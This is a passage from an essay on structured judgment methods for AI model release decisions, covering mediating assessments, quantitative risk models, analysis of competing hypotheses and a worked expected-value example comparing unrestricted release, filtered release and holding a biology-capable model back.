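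The mediating assessments protocol, which Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony described in 2019, delays the overall verdict. Before they study the case, decision-makers choose a handful of questions that should determine the outcome. Different people then answer each question separately, using facts and comparisons with similar cases. No one says whether to go ahead until the group has discussed the answers one at a time. This should keep an early impression, such as alarm at a test result, from affecting all the other answers.

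The best evidence for the protocol comes from job interviews, where the idea began. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that ratings from structured interviews correlated at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. An AI company makes only a few major releases a year, so it can't check its judgments against thousands of cases, as employers can with hires. The protocol also depends on its opening list of questions, because the later steps won't add the benefits of release if the list omits them.

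Quantitative risk models impose consistency by calculating expected harm from separate estimates. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine such models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and had experts and language models estimate how AI with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The expected harm is roughly the product of these four factors. The estimate can't rest only on how bad the outcome would be, because someone also has to estimate the number of attackers and their success rate.

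Multiplying estimates also compounds their errors. If each of the four factors is 50% too high, the result is about five times too high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). With a long chain of steps, the result can also be too low. Suppose an attack requires six steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the earlier steps succeed. The chance of completing all six is about 26%, but a cautious analyst who gives each step 60% will calculate about 5%. A model of one route to a disaster also leaves out the other routes, so its precise total may omit most of the risk.

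### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have used structured methods for much longer than AI companies have. Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency developed their best-known one, analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from collecting support for their first idea, a habit closely related to focalism.

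The method became popular before anyone had tested it properly. The RAND review *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate such techniques. In a pilot study, reports that used them covered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports, although the assumptions and logic were sometimes hard to follow. This is modest evidence that structure reduces omissions, but it doesn't show that the conclusions were more accurate.

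*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a later trial that did measure accuracy. Fifty intelligence analysts worked on a problem for which the correct probabilities could be calculated, and half of them used the method after training in it. The paper reports that the trained group was slightly less accurate than the analysts who worked however they liked, and that its probabilities were less consistent. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the analysts had worked. It found that the trained analysts had not followed all the steps, and that the evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

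The method itself is part of the problem. Dhami and colleagues point out that its answers depart from the laws of probability when some explanations start out much more likely than others. Suppose an AI company sees a burst of questions about toxins, and past experience puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the users are students rather than attackers. The questions arrive at night, which is three times as likely if the users are attackers. The odds still favour students by 33 to 1, but an analyst who only counted the evidence against each explanation would count the timing against students and suspect an attack.

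In the same trial, Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts. If no other cause were possible, the simplest version of this adjustment would scale the three teams' 60%, 40% and 30% from the opening section down to 46%, 31% and 23%. The adjustment takes a few minutes and no training, but it works only for outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility, and most lists of AI risks meet neither condition.

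### One release review from start to finish

An invented example can show which of these steps matters most. A company has a new model that is good at biology and medicine. It can release the model without restrictions, release it with a filter that blocks most biology questions, or hold it back for a year. The reviewers measure each option in expected life-years over that year, with holding the model back counted as zero.

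They begin with the focal harm. They estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses the unrestricted model in a successful biological attack. Such an attack would result in the loss of 2 million life-years, so the expected loss is 2,000 life-years. The filter would prevent 90% of that.

A premortem then reveals other harms, mainly wrong medical advice and fraud, which cause the loss of 400 life-years without the filter and 350 with it. A benefits row adds quicker diagnoses and research, which save 1,800 life-years without the filter and 1,000 with it.

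The reviewers next set baselines by estimating what would happen without the model. They conclude that three-quarters of the attack risk would remain, because attackers could use other tools. They should apply the same test to the other harms and the benefits, and they find that 60% of each would still occur, because people would use a rival's model. Finally, they allow for the added risk of an attack being ten times lower or higher than their estimate.

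| Step | No restrictions | With filter | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focal harm alone | −2,000 | −200 | Hold back |
| Other harms added | −2,400 | −550 | Hold back |
| Benefits added | −600 | +450 | Filter |
| Baseline applied to the focal harm only | +900 | +600 | No restrictions |
| Baseline applied to everything | +60 | +210 | Filter |
| Same, attack risk ten times lower | +510 | +255 | No restrictions |
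| Same, attack risk ten times higher | −4,440 | −240 | Hold back |

Adding more harms made the total worse but didn't change the decision, because a review that counts only harms will always favour holding the model back. Adding the benefits changed the decision. It changed again when the reviewers applied the baseline only to the attack. This was a mistake, because they discounted the harm that attackers could do anyway but not the good that users could get elsewhere. A company eager to launch could easily make the same mistake.

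The range of estimates matters more than the central one, because each of the three options is best somewhere within it. Releasing without restrictions is best if the added annual chance of an attack is below about 1 in 6,000, and holding back is best if it is above about 1 in 770. The filter is best between those thresholds, and the central estimate of 1 in 4,000 falls comfortably between them. If the reviewers think the low, central and high estimates are equally likely, the filter is still best, but its average advantage over holding back is only 75 life-years.

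At these thresholds, focalism would make the reviewers wrongly hold the model back only if they overstated the expected harm from an attack more than fivefold. Setting four factors each 50% too high would produce an error of about that size. The reviewers would also wrongly hold the model back if they unpacked the attack into six overlapping scenarios, gave each one the original 1 in 4,000 and added them up to get 1 in 667.

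The reviewers merely assumed that the filter would stop 90% of the added risk. At the central estimate, it is the best choice only if it stops more than 60%, so its effectiveness also deserves a closer look. Mougan and colleagues recommend weighing what a test would reveal against the burden of running it. By that standard, the company should spend the next month trying to get past its own filter rather than refining its estimate of fraud losses.
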